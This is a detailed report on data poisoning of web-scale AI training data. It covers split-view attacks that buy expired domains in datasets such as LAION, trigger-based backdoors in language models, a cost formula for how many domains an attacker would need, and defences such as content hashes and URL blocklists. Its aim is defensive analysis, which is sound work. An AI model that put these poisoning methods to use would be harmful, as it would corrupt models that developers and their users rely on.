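# Domain reputation, blocklists and provenance checks against poisoned web pages in AI training data

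## How web pages enter training data and where their source can be checked

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something its developers do not want. A poisoned document is a page that someone wrote or altered for this purpose. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Developers of language and image models gather most of their data from the open web, where anyone who pays for a domain name and server space can publish. The resulting collections of documents or images, called training corpora, therefore contain the work of millions of strangers.

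A developer who wants to keep poisoned pages out of training data can inspect a page's text or check where the page came from. Inspection can fail because poisoned text need not look odd. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added documents to a corpus that read like commit messages or forum answers, with a rule written into the prose to run a particular command when a particular trigger appears. This worked better than fake chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily. Hu and colleagues concluded that the security model of any agent (a model that acts on a computer) should include the origin of the corpus it was trained on. A web page's origin is first of all its domain.

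### Domain names and their leases

A domain name is the readable part of a web address, such as example.org. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, translates it into the numeric address of the machine that holds the site. A publisher leases the name, usually for one or a few years at a time, from a registrar, a company that sells registrations. Public registration data include the date the lease began. If the publisher stops paying, the lease lapses and anyone else can register the name.

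*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses expired domains. Whoever registers an expired domain controls every address under it, including addresses that other sites linked to, or that a dataset listed, years before. Criminals exploited the trust left in expired domains long before anyone trained models on the web. The paper cites the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and others from which working websites still loaded JavaScript.

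They also distinguish expired domains from buyable ones. They call a domain expired if it has no DNS record, which they tested from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, counting a name only if all four lookups failed. They call an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. Speculators buy some lapsed names to resell them, and the team left those names out because buying from speculators is slow and expensive. An expired domain is therefore not always cheap, but it always has a history, unlike a fresh domain, which somebody registered recently for the first time.

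### From page to corpus

A web page can enter a training corpus only after a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, has reached it. Most open text corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly collects a large sample of the web and makes it available for free. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and 100% of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

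Common Crawl cannot fetch every page it knows of. Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, writes in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the crawler has a finite budget and picks addresses mainly by harmonic centrality. A host (roughly, a single website) scores high if a reader could reach it from many other hosts in a few clicks. The foundation publishes how many addresses it knows and how many it fetched for each host, and Ostendorff estimates that each crawl in the study left tens of millions of known good pages unfetched. A new site that no other site links to presumably starts with low priority.

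Fetched pages then go through a curation pipeline, the sequence of filters that turns raw pages into a corpus. Software first extracts the running text, removing menus and other boilerplate. Graf and colleagues, who simulated poison on real crawled pages and sent it through the Dolma 3 filters, describe three further stages. In the first, simple rules reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a URL blocklist removes pages from listed domains or addresses. A language filter then keeps a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being English. Finally, a quality classifier scores the remaining pages. Of the extracted pages that carried the planted text, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality threshold, which leaves about one in eighteen. This share, the survival rate, varies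 with the material. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), FineWeb keeps 3.0% of the archived pages of one machine-made maze of junk text, and one such page appeared in the released corpus.

A page's source can be checked at three points along this path. Before crawling, the crawler's operator can skip a host or move it down the queue. Only the operator can do this, but it protects everyone who later uses the crawl. During filtering, the developer still has every page's address and can compare it with a blocklist, an allowlist (a list of approved sources outside which nothing gets in) or registration data. The developer can repeat this check on old crawls whenever a better list appears. However, FineWeb draws on years of monthly crawls, and a registration record looked up today shows the domain's current holder, who may not be the person who published the page. At download, a user who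 fetches content afresh can test whether it still matches what the dataset's makers saw.

Current pipelines make little use of information about a page's source. Ostendorff points out that learned quality classifiers look only at the text. The closest that production pipelines come to a link-based signal is blocklists sorted by category and collections that start from links people shared on social platforms. Ostendorff scored 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers and found that differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, with the rest coming from differences between documents on the same host. A good host is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of a good page. The classifiers also measured usefulness for training, and a fluent poisoned page could score well on that.

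### Link lists and stored snapshots

Whether a check at download makes sense depends on how a dataset reaches its users. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two forms. In a distributed dataset, the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses with some accompanying text, and each user fetches the content. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image addresses with captions, works this way. Maintainers of such lists generally leave out the content because of storage cost, privacy or copyright. In a centralized dataset, a curator fetches the content once, stores it and gives users the copy. Common Crawl and the periodic dumps of Wikipedia are snapshots of this kind.

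A list of links fixes the addresses, but the content at those addresses can change. For example, if a domain changes hands after the maintainer views a picture there in 2021 and before a user downloads from the same address in 2024, the user gets whatever the new owner serves, under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning, because the makers of the dataset and its later users see different things at one address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large image datasets. They propose that the maintainer publish a content hash with each address. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The user's software then discards any file that does not match its hash.

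A later owner of a domain cannot change the copy of a page stored in a snapshot, but any poison on the page when it was copied also stays there. Even if an editor undoes a malicious change to a Wikipedia article within minutes, the change remains in the dump if the article was copied before the change was undone. A hash would not reveal the poison, because it would match the poisoned version. Defenders therefore have to judge the source when the page is crawled or later, during filtering.

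### Four routes into a corpus

Put together, leases, crawlers and the two kinds of dataset leave an outsider four ways in.

The simplest way to get poisoned pages into training data is to register a new domain, fill a site with pages and wait for a crawler. Such a site has no history and few or no incoming links, so it ranks poorly by both age and links. However, an honest new site looks the same in its first months.

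An attacker who buys an expired domain in a published link list does not need a crawler to find it, because the dataset already contains the address. Anyone who downloads the listed files after the purchase gets the new owner's files from that domain. The domain's age and past reputation would wrongly make it look trustworthy, but checking the files against their original content hashes would reveal the change.

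An expired domain that someone registers again can also enter training data through a fresh crawl. Old links still point to the domain, so a crawler that ranks hosts by their links may treat it as an established site and include its new pages in the next snapshot. New pages have no earlier hash to check against, but a defender could still notice a gap in the registration record or a sudden change in what the site publishes.

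The last route is to put content on someone else's established site through a comment form or a wiki edit. Graf and colleagues call this third-party content injection and estimate that about 0.13% of pages in Common Crawl could carry a planted comment into a corpus. Domain checks are poorly suited to this case because the site's owner is honest, and blocking the site would discard the owner's pages along with the planted text.

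### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier experiments assumed that poison had to make up a fixed share of a corpus, commonly 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than most people could place on the web, so these routes would worry developers less if the assumption held. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

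The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

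To test whether the models had learned the backdoor, the team gave each one 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, roughly how improbable the resulting text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a difference that hardly affected the result. A second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

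The figure of 250 documents is best taken as the number needed for an easy target, and it is uncertain how far it applies to harder ones. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish on cue, which is a crude behaviour, and tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and notes that earlier research had found it harder to corrupt the code a model writes or get round its safety training. Hu and colleagues have since tried to plant a harmful behaviour, making an agent download and run an attacker's script. In their tests, 250 documents did not work at any of the three model sizes, but far larger doses did.

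Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers is getting material into the dataset, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. If that is right, a defender gains more from controlling which pages get in than from worrying about the exact number of poisoned pages.

*PermaFrost-Attack* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who spreads tiny, harmless-looking fragments over many little-known websites in the hope that Common Crawl will pick them up. The researchers did not test this threat model directly. They published no pages, followed none through a crawl or a filter, and trained no model from scratch. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned (trained a little further) six finished models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on paired examples. Each pair contained a harmful request with a refusal, and the same request plus a trigger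 with a compliant answer.

Afterwards, the trigger turned refusal into compliance on 12% to 24% of test prompts, depending on the model, but it turned compliance into refusal on 15% to 27%. The reverse effect was more common in three of the six models, which casts doubt on whether the backdoor worked. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 33 prompts per model. Most of the paper concerns the geometry of the models' internal computations. It provides no evidence that scattered small payloads would get past crawlers and filters, and its claim that they would be hard to spot is an assumption.

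### Counting the domains

Since the number of documents matters more than their share, one can ask how many domains an attacker would have to pay for. Graf and colleagues supply the starting point: someone who wants n poisoned documents in a corpus, when each attempt succeeds with probability p, must make n/p attempts. Breaking p into its parts and grouping pages by domain gives

domains needed = n / (m × q × s × (1 − d))

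An attacker wants n poisoned documents in the finished corpus and puts m pages on each domain. The crawler fetches each page with probability q, the curation pipeline keeps a share s of the fetched pages, and a source check removes a share d of the attacker's domains. Each domain then contributes m × q × s × (1 − d) documents on average, so the attacker needs n / (m × q × s × (1 − d)) domains. Multiplying that number by the price of a registration gives the cost.

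In the formula, removing half of the attacker's domains doubles the number needed, and removing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. The formula also assumes that its terms are independent, which they are not. A crawler with a limited budget per host will not fetch ten times as much from a site with ten times the pages, so q tends to fall as m grows. The crawler would also have skipped some of the unlinked domains that a check removes, so d should count only domains whose pages the crawler actually fetched. Otherwise the formula counts the same obstacle twice and overstates the effect of the check.

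For an expired domain in a link list, m is the number of listed addresses under that domain, and q is close to one for anybody who downloads the full list. Verifying hashes brings d close to one as well. For comments and wiki edits, the attacker buys no domains, so cost can't be counted per domain, and Graf and colleagues' simpler n/p is the right count. The formula never includes the honest sites that a check removes along with the poisoned ones. That loss has to be measured separately, since a blocklist or an age limit can raise d simply by excluding more of everything.

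## Expired domains in LAION and other image datasets, and content hashes

Large image datasets mostly reach users as lists of links, so a lapsed domain can do more harm there than in a stored text corpus. The best-known lists come from LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), LAION's researchers took image links from Common Crawl's archive, along with each image's alternative text, the short description in a page's code. Their largest list, LAION-5B, holds 5.86 billion pairs of links and text. It is hard to tell how much current image generators still depend on these lists, because developers have become wary of disclosing their training data.

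### What the buyer of an expired domain controls

Carlini and colleagues first posted their study in 2023 and published it at a security conference in 2024. It describes split-view poisoning, an attack that requires no contact with a dataset's maintainers. Maintainers usually don't change a published list of image URLs and captions, so anyone who registers an expired domain on the list can serve new images under the old captions while the list stays the same.

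Someone who buys an expired domain does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new file for as long as somebody pays for the domain. A vandal on Wikipedia, by contrast, has to time an edit to the minutes before a snapshot. The buyer cannot change the dataset's captions or add URLs to it, so they can only put new images under captions that other people wrote years earlier.

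The study leaves out other ways of gaining the same control, such as breaking into a working website or altering unencrypted traffic. Domains expire constantly, and buying one takes little skill.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

Counting expired domains overstates what an attacker could buy, since some names are unavailable and others are expensive. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked registrars for the prices of the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. They ranked the buyable ones by images per dollar and calculated the share of each dataset that $1,000 would cover. The calculation left out cheaper or less prominent domains below the top 10,000, so the shares are minimums.

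| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
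| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. In earlier experiments on uncurated image data, poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, and some attacks worked with a tenth of that.

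Older lists tend to have a larger share of links on expired domains, a relation the paper describes as direct. The pattern is clear in the three face datasets at the top of the table, which match pictures to people's names. It is weaker among the captioned datasets, where COYO-700M had a larger share on expired domains than Conceptual Captions 3M, which is four years older. The kinds of sites a list draws on presumably matter too. The three LAION lists from 2022, which together make up LAION-5B, had a small share of their links on expired domains, but that was still roughly 24 million links.

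Falcon RefinedWeb is a text corpus for language models, so text datasets are exposed as well as image datasets. The exposure affects only users who download the listed URLs again.

A newly released list can be vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, so some of the domains had expired before anyone could download it.

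### Who was still downloading

Expired domains would matter little if researchers had stopped downloading images from the listed URLs and shared old copies instead. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request to them for twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. A note on each home page offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

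About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search crawlers and other visitors. The team counted an internet address as a downloader only if it met two conditions:

- it had requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on the team's domains, with at least one from each of the six;
- at least half of its requests to those domains were for links in the dataset.

Only 64 of the 2,401 internet addresses that requested Conceptual Captions 3M images in a typical month met the strict rule for identifying dataset downloaders. The order of requests supported the classification, since many downloaders went through the links in the random order in which the dataset lists them, which a search crawler would have no reason to do.

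The team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. According to the paper, this figure covers six months, although the server ran for twelve. The count probably misses a good many people, because it excludes laboratories that spread a download over several machines and anyone who took only part of a list. Most people use the billion-image datasets in part. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en. The logs also do not show how many of the downloads led to a trained model, or whether anybody used the resulting models.

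About 77% of the traffic in the logs carried the identification text that img2dataset, a free tool for downloading lists of images, sends by default. Its settings therefore determine how much protection most users get.

### The search for real attacks

The weakness had existed for years, so somebody might already have exploited it. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. They took the date of each domain's last purchase from public registration records. Either change alone is common and usually innocent, but an attack through a purchased domain would involve both.

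"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked for existing attacks first in Conceptual Captions 3M, because the original image files from 2018 were available. Among domains with more than ten images, comparing how the images looked turned up one suspicious domain. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact files instead flagged two more domains. Both were false alarms, because the owners had renewed the domains after letting them lapse and the sites had saved their images in a new format.

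For LAION-400M, the team had no original files, only embeddings, which are lists of numbers an image model uses to represent a picture's content. They compared the embeddings released in November 2021 with those of their own downloads from April and August 2022. By their threshold, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, about 45% of the dataset. Three quarters of the domains hosted at least one changed image. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

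The jump before April and the small rise after it suggest that some of the difference came from how the images were processed rather than from changes on the websites. A threshold that flags nearly half a dataset also does little to narrow the search. The examined domains were a tiny fraction of the 4.2 million with changes, and an attacker who wanted a few thousand pictures would have had no reason to stand out. The result for Conceptual Captions 3M is stronger because the team had the original files and checked every domain above the cut-off, but it covers only one small dataset, up to the time of the check.

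### What a thousand images did

Earlier researchers had poisoned CLIP-style models, which learn to match pictures with text, using three million images and full control of the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still succeed with a dataset more than a hundred times larger and captions written by others. They replaced images only in their own copy of LAION-400M, and only where the domain was for sale. They then trained a CLIP model, which many other systems use as a component.

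In one test, the researchers tried to make the model mistake an unrelated picture for a chosen object. For each of ten objects, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions already mentioned it, and the attack worked for 60% of the objects. In the other test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat ten harmless pictures as obscene. They again replaced 1,000 images for each picture, and 90% of the attempts succeeded. For each test, the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

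A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, far below the 0.01% that $60 could buy, so the attacker's main constraint is finding cheap domains with suitable captions. The team evidently found enough for common objects, but a rare subject might not appear in a thousand captions on domains that are for sale. Each success rate comes from only ten targets, and the team trained a single model on all the replaced images at once, up to 20,000 of them. They did not try fewer than a thousand images per target, so the experiment does not show the minimum an attack needs.

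### The hash check and the tools that skip it

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer compute a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number, from each image file while collecting the dataset. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Because checking downloads against these hashes does not depend on who owns the domain, it detects images altered through a break-in at a working site or in transit, as well as those replaced by a new owner.

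When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only the two small face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of their images. LAION-5B published hashes of the link and caption text, which stay the same even if the image at the link changes. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to verify hashes to img2dataset and put a backup copy of hashes online for the datasets where they had the original files or something close to them.

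Published hashes protect only people whose download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub have no official download program, so people use third-party scripts. The team examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found one per dataset that verified hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but the PubFig script required the user to run a separate program afterwards.

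The dominant tool, *img2dataset*, also makes the check optional. According to its documentation (Beaumont, 2021), the program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every image but compares it with the dataset's hash only if the user turns verification on. Beaumont recommends this to users who want to be "extra safe" and adds that it also drops some good images that websites have changed slightly. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the code in April 2025, the last change was from August 2024. Because the program saves the hashes anyway, a team that skipped the check can compare them with the maintainer's list later, provided both used the same hash function.

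The example command in the documentation uses MD5, an older hash function. Researchers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, but it remains impractical to make a new file that matches the hash of an existing one, as the buyer of an expired domain would have to do. MD5 would therefore still stop this attack, though SHA-256 is safer.

The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked the protection, and that three more had come out without it after they posted the paper. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's novelty, but it makes defending a dataset look simpler than it is. Carlini and colleagues also report that LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because many people prefer a more accurate model to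 a more secure one.

### What the check throws away

Checking hashes can discard much of a dataset. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again and compared the files with those of 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the live images, and left a third of the original dataset. Nearly all of these changes were presumably innocent. Sites recompress, crop and resize their images or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash.

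About 1% of this dataset, some 34,000 images, sat on expired domains in 2022. A user who checked hashes would therefore have discarded roughly fifty changed images for every image that a stranger could conceivably have taken over, and the ratio is higher if only cheap domains are counted. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, raises the same objection to hash checks on LAION's two-billion-image list, since the check excludes a picture even if the site has only re-encoded it.

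The share would probably differ for other material. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025, with a document index and a tool for fetching the documents again. In this corpus, 58% of the distinct PDF texts appeared in more than one crawl, compared with 32% of the distinct web texts.

Web pages are harder to check this way because a new date or menu item changes the file even if the article stays the same. Idahl and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their identifiers from the extracted text, but a rewritten sentence or a different extraction program still produces a new identifier. The figure for web texts is low partly because a single crawl reaches about half of the sites' pages, but it also suggests that hashes of ordinary web pages would go out of date quickly.

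Developers already discard much of what they download. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes a fresh download of DataComp, another large list of image links. About 76% of the entries downloaded successfully, but only 40% were usable in the end, mainly because the team rejected small pictures. A size rule removes images that the developers consider poor, but a hash mismatch doesn't indicate poor quality. If a site's owner replaces a picture with a sharper copy, the new file fails the hash check just as a poisoned one would.

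*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined a random sample of *CommonPool*, the pool of links behind DataComp, and found that the images that failed to download were not the worst ones. They were on average slightly larger than the rest and matched their captions slightly better. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had records for only 21.3% of the failed links, so old copies could replace at most about a fifth of the missing images.

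### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Checking images against a perceptual hash would keep most of those that websites have merely re-encoded. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks, and it stays the same or nearly the same when a photograph is shrunk or compressed more heavily. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. The check would also have rejected the speculator's advertisement, which looked nothing like the original pictures.

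An attacker can exploit the same tolerance by altering a poisoned image until its fingerprint matches the original's. Other researchers have fooled perceptual hashes this way, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that such hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They did not train a model on images altered to pass the check, so they have not shown that the poison survives the alteration. Passing the check would also take some skill, whereas buying the domain takes almost none. Carlini and colleagues list looser checks for near-duplicates as a subject for further research.

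Their search for real attacks suggests a compromise that would discard fewer images. They looked only at domains where both the owner and the content had changed, and in Conceptual Captions 3M the exact-file version of this test flagged three domains. A developer could apply the hash check only to domains that have changed hands and keep re-encoded pictures from everywhere else. The check would then miss a break-in at a site that never changed hands. It would also depend on registration records for millions of domains, which can be wrong or missing.

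### Poison that was there first

Hashes cannot help if a stranger buys an expired domain before the crawler's first visit, because the published hash will match the stranger's picture. This is a practical risk because there is a gap between collecting links and publishing the dataset. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent almost a year gathering links. If they had computed the hashes at the end of that year rather than on each first visit, the hashes would have matched any images swapped in the meantime. Hashes from a later download have the same weakness, and some of the backup hashes come from data that is only close to the original.

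General web crawls have no trusted first version to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to later work. This rule would favour widely copied material and exclude a photograph that appears only on its maker's own site.

The check also depends on the maintainer's list being trustworthy. Someone who broke into the maintainer's server could change the links and the hashes together. The paper proposes public logs of each release so that users can notice if they have received different versions.

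### Link lists since the warning

Some later lists do include hashes. *DataComp* (2023), published two months after Carlini and colleagues first posted their study, has an index with a SHA-256 hash for every image, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". Participants download the images with img2dataset, so the hash again protects only those who verify it when downloading.

LAION revised its own list for a different reason, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B in late 2023. LAION took the dataset offline and compared it with lists of known links and image hashes from child protection organisations, then released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). According to Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry contains the link and a hash of the image file. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links from a list of 5.5 billion pairs,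 and that people with older copies can use the new list to work out what to delete. Hugging Face has disabled access to one user's copy of the original, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the revised list.

Such revisions could also remove links to expired domains. These links return nothing, so deleting them loses no images that anyone could have downloaded, and it prevents anyone who later buys the domains from reaching users of the new list. Maintainers would have to repeat the deletion often, because domains keep expiring, and it would not help people who still use the old file. It would also miss domains that somebody has already bought, because those have DNS records again.

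Other maintainers have stopped relying on links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a set of public domain pictures, stores the images themselves. The paper explains that other people can change what a web link returns, and that without an archive the links would need regular monitoring. Storing the images is possible because nobody holds copyright in them. LAION can't do the same so freely with billions of images from other people's sites, and it still publishes links. Its *News & releases* page lists LAION-DISCO-12M, a collection of 12 million links to YouTube samples, all on one company's domain, which is unlikely to lapse.

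When a dataset offers only links, users tend to check for broken downloads, which cause obvious errors, but those checks do not detect a replaced picture. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs published as a file of links and labels. Its download program accepts an image only if it has arrived complete, which excludes partial files and error pages with an image's file name, and tries another link whenever one fails. A complete picture from a domain's new owner would pass. It would also pass the check in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which sampled 10,000 pairs from a cleaned LAION list and asked each server only whether the file was available. The researchers needed a sample of natural images and had no reason to expect an attack, so this check was reasonable for their purpose.

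Nobody appears to have repeated the count of expired and buyable domains in these datasets since 2023. People are still re-registering expired domains, at a rate of about 65,000 a day in the first half of 2026, according to the security company Infoblox in TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. If exposure keeps growing with age, the LAION lists should have a larger share of expired links now than they had in 2022. The size of the increase is a guess, because the table's older datasets range from about 1% to more than 6%. Some of the expired domains will also have been re-registered by now, and a new check of DNS records would count them as live.

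## URL blocklists in RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Dolma 3

Hashes are of little use for crawled text, so most open pipelines check each page's URL against a blocklist. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that begins with this check, because looking up a URL takes far less computation than extracting and classifying a page's text. Later corpora copied much of this design, including the blocklist.

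### One list from Toulouse

RefinedWeb's developers used an existing blocklist from a university in Toulouse, France. Schools and universities use the list to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the paper on the OSCAR corpus, uses the same list under the name UT1. It explains that people add sites by hand, while robots look for more through known indexes, search engines and addresses already collected. The list's maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. The adult section had roughly 3.7 million records when the OSCAR team used it, and about 4.5 million in the copy RefinedWeb used.

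The RefinedWeb team chose ten of UT1's categories, with about 4.6 million entries. Adult sites make up 98.9% of these. Phishing and malware sites come next with 42,445 entries, less than 1%. The remaining categories cover dating, gambling, chat, hate, file hosting and sites related to denial-of-service attacks. The team included file hosts because their pages contain little usable prose. It preferred to filter adult sites by URL because text classifiers tend to remove too much writing by minorities, and lists of banned words tend to remove legal and medical pages.

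FineWeb began as an attempt to reproduce RefinedWeb openly. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reuses part of RefinedWeb's setup and gives the URL blocklist's purpose as removing adult content. The dataset's card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, also mentions malicious websites. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the corpus to other languages, starts from the same filtered pages, so the blocklist affects text in every language.

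Dolma 3 is the training corpus of the Olmo 3 language models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers removed pages whose URLs contain banned words or parts of words from the lists used for FineWeb and RefinedWeb. At least three of the four corpora therefore use RefinedWeb's URL filter or one derived from it, and a site missing from RefinedWeb's lists is likely to get past all three.

The fourth, TxT360, comes from LLM360, a project that publishes its models along with their training data. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM360 K2* that the pipeline removes documents from known adult websites, but they do not give the size or origin of the list of sites. Their own model, K2 Diamond, was ready before TxT360 and took 47% of its training data from RefinedWeb.

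### How an address matches

In an address such as blog.example.org/post, a rule can apply to the whole host name, the domain example.org, or the path after the slash. The Apache Software Foundation documents a filter for its Nutch web crawler that supports all three. A host rule must match the entire host name, so a host rule for example.org does not cover blog.example.org. A domain rule covers the domain and everything under it. The operator can restrict either kind to certain paths. The filter accepts any address that no rule matches, so it lets new domains through by default.

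Corpus pipelines tend to use less precise rules. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that reduces each URL to its registered domain, the part that somebody leases, and looks for an exact match in the UT1 blocklist. It removes pages that match any category before analyzing their text. This catches every subdomain of a listed domain but handles shared blogging platforms badly. Listing the platform's own domain removes all its blogs, while a listing for a single blog is missed because the pipeline looks up only the platform's domain.

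RefinedWeb adds three levels of rules based on words in the URL. The most explicit words match even inside longer strings, because some sites break words up to avoid filters. A second list matches only whole words. The mildest words, such as "webcam", lead to removal only if two of them appear together, which protects most medical and legal pages. The developers also avoided short strings that occur inside neutral words like "Massachusetts".

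These word rules are the only part of the filter that can remove a new domain before anyone has reported it. They work for pornography because such sites use adult words in their names, but someone who plants poisoned documents has no reason to do that.

### How much the lists remove

URL filters remove very little of a crawl:

| Pipeline | Material | Filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | test sample of 832 million pages | UT1, before corrections | 0.73% |
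| Dolma 3 | 252.6 billion documents from 2013 to 2024 | lists from FineWeb and RefinedWeb | roughly 1% |
| *FLUX* | sample of a crawl from March 2025 | UT1 | 0.26% |
| *FLUX* | same sample | word rules | 0.08% |

The figures come from different crawls and pipelines, so the gap between 0.26% and 1% may have several causes. All the figures are small compared with what the other filters removed. Dolma 3's simple rules together removed 76% of its documents, and the URL filter accounts for about one percentage point of that. For FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and their co-authors report the combined effect of the blocklist, a language filter and some quality rules. These left about 36 trillion tokens, and small test models trained on the filtered text did better than models trained on unfiltered text.

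The share of pages a blocklist removes does not show how many unwanted pages it missed. To measure that, the developers would have had to judge a sample of the pages that passed. Hugging Face warns on FineWeb's dataset card that a significant number of documents in the dataset could be considered toxic or harmful despite the URL filtering. Some of these presumably come from ordinary sites that no list of adult domains would include, but the warning still suggests that a list of millions of domains misses many pages of the kind it was made to block.

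### No list against poisoning

As far as the published descriptions show, none of these lists was built to stop data poisoning. The closest categories are phishing and malware, which cover sites that steal visitors' passwords or infect their computers, whereas a poisoned document can be harmless to everyone who reads it.

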